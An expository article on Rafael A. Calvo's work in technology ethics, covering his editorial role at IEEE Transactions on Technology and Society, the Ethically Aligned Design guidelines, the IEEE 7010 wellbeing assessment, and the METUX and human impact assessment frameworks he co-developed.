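# Rafael A. Calvo's work on technology ethics in IEEE journals and standards

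## Calvo's IEEE roles and the journal Calvo helped to edit

Rafael A. Calvo is a professor at Imperial College London's Dyson School of Design Engineering who studies how to design technology that supports people's wellbeing, mainly in mental health, medicine and education. Calvo's earlier work, at the University of Sydney, was largely in affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with systems that detect and respond to human emotion. The Australian Research Council appointed Calvo a Future Fellow in 2015 to study the design of technology that supports wellbeing, and Calvo moved to Imperial in July 2019, according to the biography in *Next 20 years* (2020), Imperial Tech Foresight's interview with Calvo.

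Calvo has done much of his work on ethics through the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes research and issues technical standards. His interview with Imperial Tech Foresight gives some idea why. He said engineers often believe that technology is value-neutral and that they need only worry about whether an algorithm is accurate. Professional organisations were hurrying to write ethical guidelines, he said, but it remained unclear how to apply them. He added that engineers would need to work with people from other disciplines, since ethics and the psychology of wellbeing fall outside traditional engineering practice.

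Calvo has worked on both the standards and publishing sides of IEEE, which follow separate procedures. Working groups draft standards, a wider group votes on them, and a board of the IEEE Standards Association approves the result. IEEE's member societies run journals, in which editors and reviewers judge each paper individually and a published article carries only its authors' authority. On the standards side, Calvo took part in the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, the volunteer programme that produced *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition*, a set of ethical guidelines. IEEE's standards arm also issued IEEE 7010, a voluntary recommended practice of 2020 for assessing how such systems affect human wellbeing. Calvo also helped to edit *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, a peer-reviewed journal launched in 2020 by IEEE's Society on Social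 Implications of Technology (SSIT).

### Who ran the journal

The founding editor-in-chief was Katina Michael, now of Arizona State University. Michael signed the launch notice, IEEE SSIT's *SSIT Launches* (2019), in that role, and the names of five co-editors follow hers: Calvo, Samuel Fosso-Wamba, Roba Abbas, George Roussos and Eusebio Scornavacca.

Calvo was still "co-editor" in the July 2020 interview and in the September 2023 speakers' biographies for University of Zurich's *Workshop* (2023) on the ethics of emotion computing. Abbas had joined Michael as a second editor-in-chief in May 2023. An older version of IEEE SSIT's *Transactions on T&S Editorial Board* from this period lists Calvo, Roussos and Kathleen Vogel as the three co-editors under them. The 2026 version lists Calvo as one of seven senior editors. Roussos and Jordan Richard Schoenherr took over the editorship in January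 2026. IEEE SSIT's *New EIC/Co-EIC of IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society Appointed* (2025) had announced the change in July 2025, as Michael was completing a second three-year term.

The change from co-editor to senior editor was probably a change of title more than of job. The launch notice listed both Calvo and Roussos as co-editors, but the 2025 announcement describes Roussos as a founding senior editor. Michael, Abbas and Roussos (2023) already counted Calvo in the "Senior Editor team" in *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*, an editorial looking back on the journal's start.

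A co-editor had some say over individual manuscripts. Each submission first gets a basic desk review, and a co-editor acting as administrator tells the authors if it is out of scope, badly written or wrongly referenced. Papers that pass go to an associate editor and to reviewers. Co-editors and the editor-in-chief then advise on whether to accept, revise or reject them. IEEE SSIT does not specify whose view prevails when they disagree. Others made most decisions about the journal as a whole. The editor-in-chief picked the subject experts for the editorial board, a publications board was responsible for setting submission guidelines and the types of paper allowed, and a steering committee was meant to direct the journal towards neglected problems. There is therefore little basis for crediting Calvo with the journal's overall direction.

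### From proposal to first issue

SSIT already had a magazine, published since 1982, and a newsletter, but no "transactions", IEEE's word for a journal of full-length research. John Impagliazzo, the society's vice president of publications, had wanted one since 2014, and other board members agreed that the society was falling short of its mission without one. Cost was a concern because SSIT is small and a new journal takes staff time.

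In 2016, after two years of talk, the society put Michael, then editor of the magazine, in charge of a full proposal to the periodicals committee of IEEE's Technical Activities Board. The proposal had to pass through five stages. A market survey of IEEE's readership followed in 2018. IEEE requires one for every new periodical, to add data to the sponsoring society's own arguments. The first issue came out in March 2020, with the IEEE Computer Society and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society as co-sponsors. In *Be Well*, a message to members, SSIT's president, Dent (2020), thanked Michael for leading the journal and Impagliazzo for the work of getting it approved.

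According to the launch notice, every paper had to be two, six or ten pages long and include a research aim or question, a comprehensive literature review, a method, results and a conclusion. The editors would look favourably on papers with multidisciplinary content and on teams that joined engineers with people from business, law, the humanities or the social sciences. Calvo called for the same collaboration in the interview, but in the notice it was the policy of the whole editorial team.

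### What the founders asked of a paper

The founders also agreed on ten "foundational pillars" for the work they wanted. In the 2023 editorial, Michael, Abbas and Roussos present these as the product of group discussion, without saying who contributed what. Calvo did not sign that editorial. The pillars are evidence of the journal's aims while Calvo was helping to edit it, but only weak evidence of Calvo's own opinions. Four of them relate most directly to making ethics part of engineering.

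Under *human responsibility*, the editors write that engineers typically ask whether a new idea can be done. They want engineers to also ask whether it should be done and, if so, how to get the most beneficial outcome for everyone. They hold people, not the technology, responsible for what reaches the market. In the December 2023 issue, Timothy Pote, Nicole Asbeck and Alan Asbeck took this approach to industrial exoskeletons, which already exist and which workers wear to avoid injury. They asked whether an employer may make wearing one compulsory. Their concerns included the employer's power over the worker, privacy, whether the device fits every body, and whether a stronger worker will simply be given more work.

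The pillar on *multi-stakeholder decision-making* is based on the criticism that decisions about technology often leave out the people they affect. Papers should show how technical choices and human values interact "wherever relevant", which gives reviewers wide discretion. Michael Dizon's study of encryption, in the same December issue, showed this interaction by examining trust from the standpoint of the general public, business and government.

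The journal's rules on *evidence* are more definite. It encourages research from primary sources, gathered from people directly or through devices they carry. Authors who deposit data should have obtained informed consent and removed anything that identifies a participant, and other researchers should be able to access and reuse the data. The editors also say the journal does not condone web scraping or unauthorised surveillance of private communities. Research that uses social media can still be published, and the December issue included a paper that used it as a source of feedback on water quality. Under a related pillar, the journal welcomes advocacy if primary evidence supports it.

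The last pillar, *clear outcomes*, has the most direct link to practice. A paper should offer something readers can act on, such as a design improvement, a new tool, a policy recommendation or a technology impact assessment (a structured study of a project's likely effects). Shared data sets may count too. The pillar governs what authors offer, but editors can't control whether anyone uses it.

### Calvo's special issue and editorials

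Calvo's most visible contribution as an editor was a special issue, "After COVID-19: Crises, Ethics, and Socio-Technical Change". It filled volume 3, issue 4, the last of 2022, according to the contents list in IEEE SSIT's *TTS Vol 3 Issue 4 Special Issue* (2023). The four-year editorial mistakenly lists it as issue 3. Calvo led a team of six guest editors, with Sebastian Deterding, Catherine Flick, Christoph Lütge, Alison Powell and Karina Vold.

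Guest editors had more control than a co-editor ordinarily did. They chose the theme, and under the *Call for Papers* for IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society, two of them had one week to reject each submission or send it for full review. Two anonymous reviewers and a meta-reviewer, who weighs the other reviews, would then aim to decide within three weeks.

The call also contains the fullest version of the editors' argument. A crisis speeds up technological change, as when governments around the world rolled out contact-tracing apps. It also changes what the public and politicians want from researchers. Technology ethics is usually slow on purpose because it values deliberation, long-term anticipation and careful vetting of evidence, but a government in a pandemic wants concrete guidance at once. Emergency measures also tend to stay. The editors' example was the surveillance introduced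 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was considered exceptional and temporary at the time. If this is right, ethical review arrives too late in the cases where a hasty decision will last longest. The editors therefore wanted to know what kinds of ethics and regulation could work quickly enough in a crisis.

Seven research papers made it into the issue:

- Ehsan Nabavi argued for computing and modelling that is "more responsible, less technical".
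- Stavroula Rizou and two co-authors wrote on privacy across borders, with an emphasis on AI.
- Himanshi Allahabadi and more than fifty co-authors assessed the trustworthiness of a deep-learning system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients.
- Fahim Sufi, Imran Razzak and Ibrahim Khalil used AI to track the anti-vaccination movement on social media.
- Ellen Hohma and colleagues, among them the guest editor Lütge, surveyed how users of contact-tracing apps saw individuality and fairness.
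- Marta Gomez-Barrero and colleagues reviewed the challenges and opportunities for biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits.
- Giovanni Pilato and colleagues proposed personalised route planning that balances the wish for company against the risk of infection.

The collection is mixed. Some papers examine health surveillance, and at least one, on the anti-vaccination movement, uses a form of it. The assessment of the lung-scoring system comes closest to meeting the call for papers, because it examines the ethics of a tool built for the emergency. In their guest editorial, *After COVID-19*, Calvo, Deterding and colleagues (2022) described the articles as showing "the quandaries of our increasingly datafied health systems", which is a more modest result than a form of ethics fit for crises.

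The finished issue also came out more than a year after the September 2021 date promised in the call, which illustrates the editors' own point about slowness. Accepted papers were due to go online as they were ready, which would have lessened the effect of the delay.

Calvo also signed some of the journal's regular editorials. IEEE SSIT's *2020 Issues* credits Calvo with only one of the four from the first year, "Manufacturing Consent: The Modern Pandemic of Technosolutionism", in the June issue. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as if technology alone could fix them. Calvo also criticised it in the interview a month later, saying that engineering alone cannot deliver trust in technology. Michael, Abbas, Roussos, Scornavacca and Fosso Wamba signed the editorial too, and the same six signed "Smart Infrastructure and Technology Systems Ethics", which opened the March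 2021 issue on that theme. The issue's papers, listed in IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Transaction on Technology and Society, Volume 2, Issue 1, 2021* (2021), included a case study of municipal surveillance in Seattle and another on the ethics of delivery drones in Malawi. Because six people signed each editorial, it is impossible to tell which ideas were Calvo's. Calvo also co-wrote a paper on two frameworks for ethical design, published in the journal's first issue.

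### Four years in numbers

By the end of 2023 the journal had published 16 issues containing 112 articles (counting editorials), and 11 special issues. Michael, Abbas and Roussos also counted the index terms that IEEE's online library generates for each article. "Ethics" applied to 37 articles and "AI" to 36, about a third each, and some articles may well have both terms. "Law" applied to 18, "COVID-19" to 12 and "privacy" to 11. Calvo's special issue alone had seven research papers on COVID-19, so one guest-edited issue can probably account for most of the articles on a topic in a journal this small.

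Readers in each of 24 countries downloaded the journal's articles more than 1,000 times, with the most downloads in the United States, India and China. Its authors gave 325 different affiliations. Usage grew faster from 2022 onwards. The two most cited articles dealt with biometrics, bias and facial recognition, while the three most popular in IEEE's own library were about AI. The journal's own editors compiled these figures for a celebratory editorial, but this is still a respectable start for a new journal from a small society.

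The download and citation figures don't show whether engineers work differently. A download may come from a working engineer, a philosopher or a student, and a citation shows only that another author found the paper useful for writing a paper. The editors' own pillar on clear outcomes suggests a better measure: how many of the recommended design changes companies made, and how many of the proposed assessments anyone carried out. Michael, Abbas and Roussos don't report either number.

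## The IEEE ethics guidelines and the wellbeing standard

Guidelines and standards affect engineering practice more directly than journal articles because they set out what engineers should do. IEEE's standards arm launched the Global Initiative in April 2016 to work on both. IEEE said at the launch that several committees would propose standards projects and suggest language for codes of conduct. One committee co-chair, writing in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), welcomed the project's international reach, since most similar efforts had been national.

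### How the Global Initiative worked

Volunteers wrote the guidelines in committees, each with its own subject, such as law, personal data or autonomous weapons. More than 100 experts produced the first public draft, which came out in December 2016 with eight sections. Readers sent in over 200 pages of comments, according to IEEE's background note on the initiative. Some complained of a Western bias, and the initiative added members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The second draft, published in December 2017, had 13 sections and more than 250 contributors.

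IEEE invited comments again and posted them unedited. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* lists comments from senders including Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and 16 groups of engineering students from the University of Virginia. The first edition lists three other senders, Marc Böhlen, Gwen Ottinger and Marek Havrda, as members of its wellbeing committee, so they either were already authors when they commented or became authors later.

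The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* followed in March 2019, at nearly 300 pages. It lacks chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of highly advanced AI because the three committees responsible for them had not finished in time. According to a notice at the front, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of IEEE, so the guidelines carry less authority than an approved standard.

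Separate working groups developed the standards. Members of the Global Initiative could propose projects to IEEE, and by December 2017 it had approved eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010. They covered subjects such as transparency, algorithmic bias, children's data and fail-safe design. The last, P7010, dealt with wellbeing.

Wellbeing was also the second of the first edition's eight general principles, after human rights. The principle was that creators of autonomous and intelligent systems "shall adopt increased human well-being as a primary success criterion for development". The committees argued that the usual measures of success, such as profit, gross domestic product and consumption, leave out psychological, social and environmental effects. A company that followed the principle would have to count a profitable product that made its users' lives worse as at least a partial failure. Profit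 can still be another primary criterion, since the wording is "a primary" rather than "the primary". Despite the word "shall", the whole document is guidance for governments, businesses and the public to consider.

### Calvo's part

The biography in the University of Sydney's *Rafael Calvo* names him as a member of the Global Initiative. The first edition lists him as one of 34 members of the wellbeing committee and one of 21 members of the affective computing committee. Each committee took joint credit for its chapter, and the lists don't show who wrote which passage.

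Calvo has no documented role in drafting IEEE 7010, the standard that came out of P7010. IEEE's public record of the standard names only the chair of the working group. In the first edition's list of wellbeing committee members, three people's biographies mention work on P7010, but Calvo's does not. Some members of the working group certainly knew his research. In their paper *IEEE 7010*, Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) cite *Positive Computing*, the 2014 book by Calvo and the designer Dorian Peters, as earlier work on wellbeing in the digital era.

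### The case Calvo and Peters made in 2017

*Report Offers Guidelines for Ethics of Technology Design* (Calvo and Peters, 2017), published in the week of the second draft, is the easiest place to find Calvo's own view of the guidelines. Calvo and Peters wrote as participants who had set out with an international team to answer awkward questions: how children will relate to real people if they spend hours a day talking to Alexa, whom a victim's family sues when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, and whether it is acceptable to manipulate people's emotions if it makes them happier.

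Calvo and Peters argued that no single profession can answer these questions. Lawyers had worked on privacy and justice for the draft, psychologists and doctors on health, and economists and sociologists on the effects on disempowered groups. Calvo and Peters also pointed to a section of the draft on the technology community's failure to take ownership of its ethical responsibilities. They believed that specialisation lets technologists separate themselves from the effects of their work, and that the guidelines were a step towards ending that.

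Calvo and Peters also predicted that, once the guidelines were adopted, professional organisations, accreditation boards and educational institutions would put them into effect, so that the next generation of engineers would build ethics into their work. Relying on these bodies is sensible. An accreditation board decides whether a degree meets a profession's requirements, so a change in its rules can reach every student on the course, including those with no interest in ethics. Calvo and Peters went further and wrote that technologists and policymakers could "be held accountable for" the final recommendations, but they did not explain who would hold them accountable.

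### An example: affective computing

Calvo and Peters took their example of children and Alexa from *Affective Computing*, a chapter of the IEEE draft. *Affective Computing* argued that people learn norms partly by mirroring others, and that some machines learn in the same way. A child who talks to a machine every day might therefore pick up values that differ from those of the local community. The chapter recommended long-term studies of how habits and norms change, and training for parents, nurses, social workers and governments in spotting such influence. It added that, in the most extreme case, it should always be possible to shut down a harmful system. Calvo and Peters doubted that this would be easy in practice, giving the example of trying to forbid a child to watch YouTube.

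The 2019 version of the chapter has more detailed advice on nudging, or influencing people's behaviour or emotions through open or hidden suggestions. The committee wanted safeguards for children and for anyone who cannot give informed consent. Companies should not collect data on how susceptible a person is to nudges unless that person has opted in. A system that nudges should be able to tell an adult from a child, and its designers should monitor it for unintended consequences.

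These recommendations conflict slightly. A system may need more personal data to recognise a child, but the same chapter recommends limiting how much data organisations hold about individuals. The committee did not rank the two aims, so a designer would have to decide case by case.

The committee recommended that affective systems support people's autonomy, sense of competence and meaningful relationships. These closely match the basic psychological needs in Calvo's research, and the chapter's reading list includes a 2018 paper by Peters, Calvo and Richard Ryan. The committee also applied the idea to workplaces, advising employers to keep a core of human staff at every level of decision-making, even where machines are cheaper and more predictable.

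The advice on unforeseen effects is the vaguest. The committee says designers should restrict machine decisions that "may alter a person's life in unknown ways", but it is hard to write a restriction against something unknown. The committee's other suggestion, continuing research into where these systems help or harm wellbeing, is more practical. That research requires a way to measure wellbeing before and after people use a product, which P7010 was meant to provide.

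### From metrics standard to recommended practice

John Havens, the Global Initiative's executive director, submitted the project request in May 2017, and IEEE approved it on 15 June with Havens as chair. The request, IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), gives the example of a traffic jam, which raises gross domestic product because drivers burn more petrol, though few people would argue that the drivers are happier. The planned standard would set wellbeing metrics and a baseline of data for intelligent systems to analyse as part of "their programming and functioning", so the product itself would track wellbeing and try to raise it.

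The catalogue entry for IEEE's *P7010/D4, Jan 2020* (2020) lists an October 2019 draft as a "Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics". IEEE approved a project authorisation for the document on 7 November 2019, and by January 2020 the draft had been retitled a "Draft Recommended Practice" for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect people's wellbeing. IEEE (2020) lists Laura Musikanski, executive director of the Happiness Alliance, as the working group's chair. The board approved the text on 5 March 2020, and IEEE published it as a recommended practice on 1 May.

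The new title reflects two changes, one of which is in how strongly the document binds its users. An IEEE standard in the narrow sense states what users must do to comply, a recommended practice states what they should do, and a guide states what they can do. Schiff and colleagues, all members of the working group, say a recommended practice suited the field because people still knew little about how AI affects wellbeing. That seems right, since a mandatory metric would have to suit a self-driving car and a care robot equally well, and nobody had such a metric.

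IEEE 7010 also changed who does the work. The 2017 plan gave much of it to the system and its programmers, while the standard assigns it to the whole organisation as a wellbeing impact assessment. The standard still includes metrics, which the scope statement in IEEE (2020) describes as "specific and contextual", but they now support the assessment.

### How an IEEE 7010 assessment works

The assessment has five activities, which Schiff and colleagues set out in order.

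1. **Analysis and engagement.** The organisation writes down what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it was not meant for), who else it may affect, and which good and bad effects are likely. It then puts similar questions to users and other affected people in interviews and focus groups. A company selling AI to schools should expect to talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators.
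2. **Choosing indicators.** The organisation picks measures of wellbeing from twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, mental wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. For each indicator it records the source, the domain, the reason for the choice and any changes it made. Changes are sometimes necessary because many established indicators describe whole countries, and a product may affect only a few thousand people.
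3. **Data collection.** The organisation plans whom to ask, how and how often. It takes a baseline before people use the system and repeats the measurements afterwards. It also collects data from similar people outside the user group, for comparison.
4. **Analysis and use.** The organisation looks for changes since the baseline and for differences between the groups, then uses the results to improve the system's design and management.
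5. **Repetition.** The organisation goes round again, refining the indicators and the data plan as it learns. It can also report the results to users and the public.

The first step is difficult because, as the wellbeing committee had warned in the 2019 guidelines, better-educated or more powerful participants may dominate the discussions, and engineers may insist on deciding the technical questions alone. The committee recommended trained facilitators and allies who can speak up for weaker groups. Privacy is also a difficulty because an assessment may use health data, facial expressions or records of mouse clicks. IEEE 7010 refers users to data protection rules such as the European Union's, but it is not a data protection standard.

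Suppose a company updates its video recommendation app, and average use rises from 40 to 52 minutes a day. By the usual measures, the update is a success. But in interviews, users mention staying up late, so the company adds sleep and life satisfaction to its indicators. Over six months, users' average life satisfaction falls from 7.2 to 6.7 on a ten-point scale. Among similar people who don't use the app, it falls from 7.2 to 7.1. The drop is 0.4 points larger among users.

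The figures don't prove that the app caused the decline. People who were already becoming unhappy may have turned to it for distraction. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is difficult to attribute a change in wellbeing to one product, but argue that this is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it. The company could switch off autoplay for a random half of its users and measure life satisfaction again. If it recovers only in that half, autoplay is probably part of the cause.

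The company must then decide whether to give up some of those extra 12 minutes. IEEE 7010 does not prescribe a remedy, because the right one depends on the product. A company could complete all five activities and still leave autoplay on after learning that it makes people less satisfied with their lives.

### Uptake and the 2017 forecast

Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that there were no case studies of IEEE 7010's use when it came out. Their own examples, on self-driving cars and healthcare robots, were hypothetical. They called for companies to start using the standard, universities to teach it, and IEEE to help put it into practice by forming an "Industry Connections" group, IEEE's format for collaboration among outside organisations.

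Some of this has happened. In November 2021 IEEE approved a follow-on project to give users steps for applying IEEE 7010. One of its sponsors was the standards committee of SSIT, the society behind the journal that Calvo helped edit. The Industry Connections group exists too, and IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes its goal as continuing the work of IEEE 7010 and the wellbeing chapter. Anyone can take part without joining IEEE.

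In 2026, however, six years after the standard was published, there is little public evidence that organisations have adopted it. The flourishing initiative is still largely planning things that a widely used standard would already have. On its fuller page about the group, IEEE promises implementation guidelines, recommended indicators, practical guides for AI developers, and pilot projects to test new tools. Neither page names an organisation that has completed an assessment. Companies may have used the standard without saying so publicly, since it is free to download and nobody has to report using it.

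Some parts of the wider forecast have proved more accurate than others. Among professional organisations, at least IEEE has acted. It set up a certification programme for autonomous and intelligent systems, and it calls the successor to the Global Initiative "2.0" and includes generative AI in its scope. In June 2024, IEEE also published a standard on the subject of the affective computing chapter, IEEE 7014, which covers systems that imitate empathy. But IEEE wrote the guidelines, so its decision to build on them is weak evidence that other bodies would.

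There are some early signs that the guidelines influenced education. The first edition lists a university consortium devoted to *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the 16 sets of student comments from Virginia suggest that someone there had assigned the 2017 draft. Neither shows that engineering degrees in general changed. Evidence that accreditation boards adopted the guidelines is even harder to find, though these boards were the most likely to reach engineers who would not have engaged with the guidelines voluntarily.

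### Whether guidelines can change what developers do

In public comments on the 2017 draft, Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, wrote that trusting self-regulation "has never been wise" and asked IEEE to recommend independent third-party checks. Emil Vlad, an engineer, blamed managers more than engineers, arguing that managers neglect even basic safety because of deadlines and cost. Vlad thought the best remedy was a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

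The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a similar objection in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many statements of AI ethics resemble the principles of medical ethics, which have influenced doctors. Mittelstadt argued that medicine has four things AI development lacks: a common aim backed by a duty to the patient, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Without these, agreement on a principle may only hide disagreement about what it requires.

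IEEE 7010 is an attempt at the third of these, a method, but it is not yet proven and does little about the other three. A doctor who knowingly harms a patient can lose the right to practise, but the makers of the imaginary video app would face no comparable penalty under IEEE 7010. Their employer's interest in longer viewing also conflicts with the user's interest in sleep.

The Global Initiative's committees were meant to supply language for codes of conduct. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the effect of an existing code, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They gave 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They explicitly told some participants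 to consider the ACM's code and compared their answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observed effect.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing good principles will be enough, but it has limits. Answers to written scenarios may differ from decisions at work, and a single instruction is much weaker than years of training. The result also bears more on *Ethically Aligned Design* than on IEEE 7010, because McNamara and colleagues asked people to keep a code in mind, whereas an IEEE 7010 assessment would give them new facts. A developer who ignores a principle about wellbeing might still respond to a chart showing that users are getting unhappier, though nobody appears to have tested this.

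Schiff and colleagues give other reasons for a voluntary standard. Measuring a product's effects replaces guesses with evidence, and a company that starts measuring early will find later regulation easier to meet. Following an industry standard can also demonstrate good faith and reduce legal liability, and governments sometimes consider it when they award contracts and grants. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2016 United States research plan that considered writing AI standards into government requests for proposals.

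As members of the working group they had an interest in its success, but their point about contracts is a good one. By making it, they also partly concede the objection, because the pressure would come from the buyer. If a health service or school system refused to buy an AI product without a published IEEE 7010 assessment, the supplier would have a financial reason to carry one out, and outsiders would have something to check.

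## Calvo's methods for bringing ethics into engineering work

Calvo's work on methods addresses the gap he described in 2020 between ethical guidelines and engineering practice. In his interview with Imperial Tech Foresight, he said technologists now have to weigh privacy against safety, efficiency against justice and economy against transparency in their daily work. He wanted design methods to help with these decisions, for example when building workplace software with employees' wellbeing in mind. He had already co-written two proposals that year, one for a design process and one for a new kind of impact assessment.

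### A design process with ethics in every phase

The design process appeared in the first issue of the journal Calvo helped edit. In *Responsible AI*, Peters, Vold and colleagues (2020) noted that more than 70 sets of ethical principles for AI already existed. They argued that no principle can be broad enough for every project and still specific enough to settle a dispute in one. Fairness, for example, may call for extra support for a group in one setting but not in another. A team can, however, follow the same process each time and keep a record of its values and reasons, which outsiders can examine if something goes wrong.

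Peters and colleagues based their process on the "double diamond", a popular diagram from the UK Design Council that shows designers alternately widening and narrowing their options. They added work on wellbeing and ethics to its four phases, and added a fifth phase after launch.

1. **Research.** The team studies the people who will use the product or feel its effects, and asks experts to review what is already known. It can adapt interviews and workshops so that participants think about ethical questions too.
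2. **Insights.** The team analyses its findings using a theory of wellbeing and an ethical framework, looking for likely harms, biases and conflicts.
3. **Ideation.** Team members learn the relevant ideas from psychology and ethics before they brainstorm, so that they also look for ways to resolve the conflicts.
4. **Prototypes.** The team builds several versions and discusses the possible good and bad effects of each, ideally with users.
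5. **Evaluation in use.** The team measures what the product does to users, and also to their families, their communities and the planet. This has to wait until after launch because people use products in ways that nobody planned.

Wellbeing and ethics are separate strands because tested measures of wellbeing already exist in psychology, while fairness and democratic participation need other methods. Measuring wellbeing also doesn't determine whose wellbeing should come first when a product helps some people and harms others.

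The ethical strand is the less developed of the two. Peters and colleagues called for research into effective methods of "ethical data analysis", "ethical framing" and "ethical impact evaluation", the ethical work in three of the five phases. A team that adopts the process will know when to consider ethics but will have to work out many of the methods itself.

### Psychological needs, from the interface to society

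The second framework in the paper divides a person's experience of technology into six levels. It comes from METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a model that Peters, Calvo and Ryan presented in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (2018). They based it on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness for their wellbeing. Autonomy means acting willingly and in line with one's own values, so a person can let someone else take charge and still be autonomous. Competence is feeling capable, and relatedness is feeling connected to others.

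The table applies the model to a fitness tracker, one of the 2018 paper's examples.

| Level | What to examine | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Whether people choose the tracker freely or under pressure | Questionnaire on reasons for adopting it and expected competence |
| Interface | Controls, navigation and display | Questionnaire adapted from one for video games |
| Task | Counting steps | A version of the same questionnaire for tasks |
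| Behaviour | Exercising | Existing scales for psychological needs during exercise |
| Life | The user's overall wellbeing | Questionnaire on the tracker's effect on the user's life, or general wellbeing scales |
| Society | Effects across a population, including people without trackers | Population wellbeing scales |

The levels are useful because a product can meet a need at one level and frustrate it at another. A video game may give players a strong sense of autonomy during play, yet take so much time that they neglect work and family. A designer who measured only autonomy during play would call the game a success. The life questionnaire is meant to detect the neglect, with statements such as "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". In 2020 Peters, Vold, Robinson and Calvo extended the levels to ethical values in general. At the task level, they warned that a meal diary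 in a fitness app might contribute to eating disorders.

Self-determination theory has four decades of research behind it, but the METUX questionnaires have much less. Peters and colleagues described them as first versions that needed more thorough validation. A later study, *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, also noted that the model had yet to be validated. It reported that need satisfaction at the interface and task levels predicted students' engagement, learning and wellbeing. That result is encouraging, but prediction alone doesn't show that a better interface would improve a student's wellbeing.

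### What METUX and IEEE 7010 would each miss

IEEE 7010's twelve domains cover much more than the three psychological needs in METUX. For example, a self-driving car may give a passenger with impaired vision far more autonomy but put a taxi driver out of work. Questionnaires for passengers would not show the driver's loss. An IEEE 7010 assessment could show it through its indicators for work, if the company thought to survey taxi drivers. METUX has a level for society, but Peters, Calvo and Ryan said it would be by far the hardest level to assess and would need new methods.

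METUX is better than an IEEE 7010 assessment at locating a problem within a product. The video app company in the earlier example had to guess why its users had become less satisfied with their lives. METUX questionnaires might show high autonomy at the interface but low autonomy in life as a whole, which would suggest overuse rather than a confusing menu. The two approaches are compatible, since an IEEE 7010 assessment could include scales for psychological needs among its indicators.

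Both could overlook a harm that users don't feel. A 2023 study that Calvo co-wrote, listed by Imperial College London, tested a chatbot for people in Peru who care for someone with dementia. The carers preferred the version with generative AI because it seemed more empathic, even though they knew it might give them inaccurate information. That version would probably score well on relatedness, and a wrong answer about someone's care might not affect the score.

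### The online therapy case

A health technology company commissioned Peters, Vold, Robinson and Calvo to look for ethical problems in its field and suggest remedies. Its product was a text-based therapy programme for depression and anxiety, of the kind in which software assists a human therapist. The team reviewed the research literature, used the six levels to identify problems, and arranged its ten recommendations under five principles:

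- **Autonomy:** support users' ability to make their own choices, and be open about how the service uses and stores their data.
- Under **beneficence**, or doing good, consider everyone the service affects, study the needs of diverse groups, and support genuine human contact.
- **Non-maleficence**, or avoiding harm: prevent reliance on software from eroding people's skills, and protect patients from the stigma that a data leak could bring.
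- **Justice:** acknowledge and perhaps pay for the human work behind algorithms, and make the service accessible to people with different needs.
- **Explicability:** make the service transparent and accountable throughout.

Several findings concern people a design team could easily forget. Therapists are users too, and one who relies on software to identify problems and suggest strategies may become less effective face to face. An employee who labels therapy conversations to train an algorithm has to read distressing material and may need training to cope with it. Other findings affect small design decisions, such as what to call an app. Patients may avoid one with "mood" or "mental health" in its name because someone could see it on their phone.

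The evidence on human contact was mixed. Text removes the eye contact and body language that help therapists show empathy. But some patients of a virtual therapist, an animated figure on a screen, said they felt less judged by it, especially if they believed no human was operating it.

The case tests only a small part of the method, within the research phase, and the analysis dealt with a type of service, not the company's own product. Peters and colleagues wrote that an ideal project would also include end users, and that the company later combined their review with its own user research. They reported no resulting changes to the product and no effects on patients. Because they arranged the results by ethical principle, it is hard to tell whether the six levels revealed anything that an ordinary ethics review would have missed.

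### Human impact assessment

The other proposal, a "Human Impact Assessment for Technology", had a wider scope. Calvo, Peters and Cave made it in *Advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems*, a comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2020. They based it partly on environmental impact assessment, which was then 50 years old. That assessment requires developers in many countries to study the resources a mine or road will use and the pollution it will cause before they build it, so that a decision-maker can weigh these against the benefits.

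The analogy compares data-driven industries with a conventional factory, which uses natural resources, makes a product and leaves waste. Calvo, Peters and Cave argued that in data-driven industries, human activity is both the resource and the product, and the "waste" is harm to people and society. Companies collect data about people and capture their attention, then use both to change how they behave. In the interview, Calvo blamed business models that "extract" time and attention, and gave the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook as examples. He said that if a company earns more the longer people stay, its engineers will spend their days devising ways to herd people towards staying longer.

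The analogy works well for side effects, since a video platform, like a polluting factory, may not bear the cost of the harm it causes. It works less well for the resource, because someone who watches videos all evening may consider the time well spent, whereas a felled tree is gone. Hours of use therefore can't measure damage the way tonnes of chemical waste can. Calvo and colleagues acknowledged that the most important effects of these systems are often subjective, and proposed measuring them with social science methods, including scales for autonomy and wellbeing. They also pointed out that people, unlike the natural environment, can speak for themselves and should have a say.

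The timing would also differ from that of environmental assessment. A bridge changes little once it is finished, but updates can alter software overnight, and some systems keep learning from new data. Calvo, Peters and Cave therefore wanted assessment to begin early in design, involve the technology's makers, and continue after release. They contrasted this with a proposal by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, for public agencies to assess automated decision systems when buying them.

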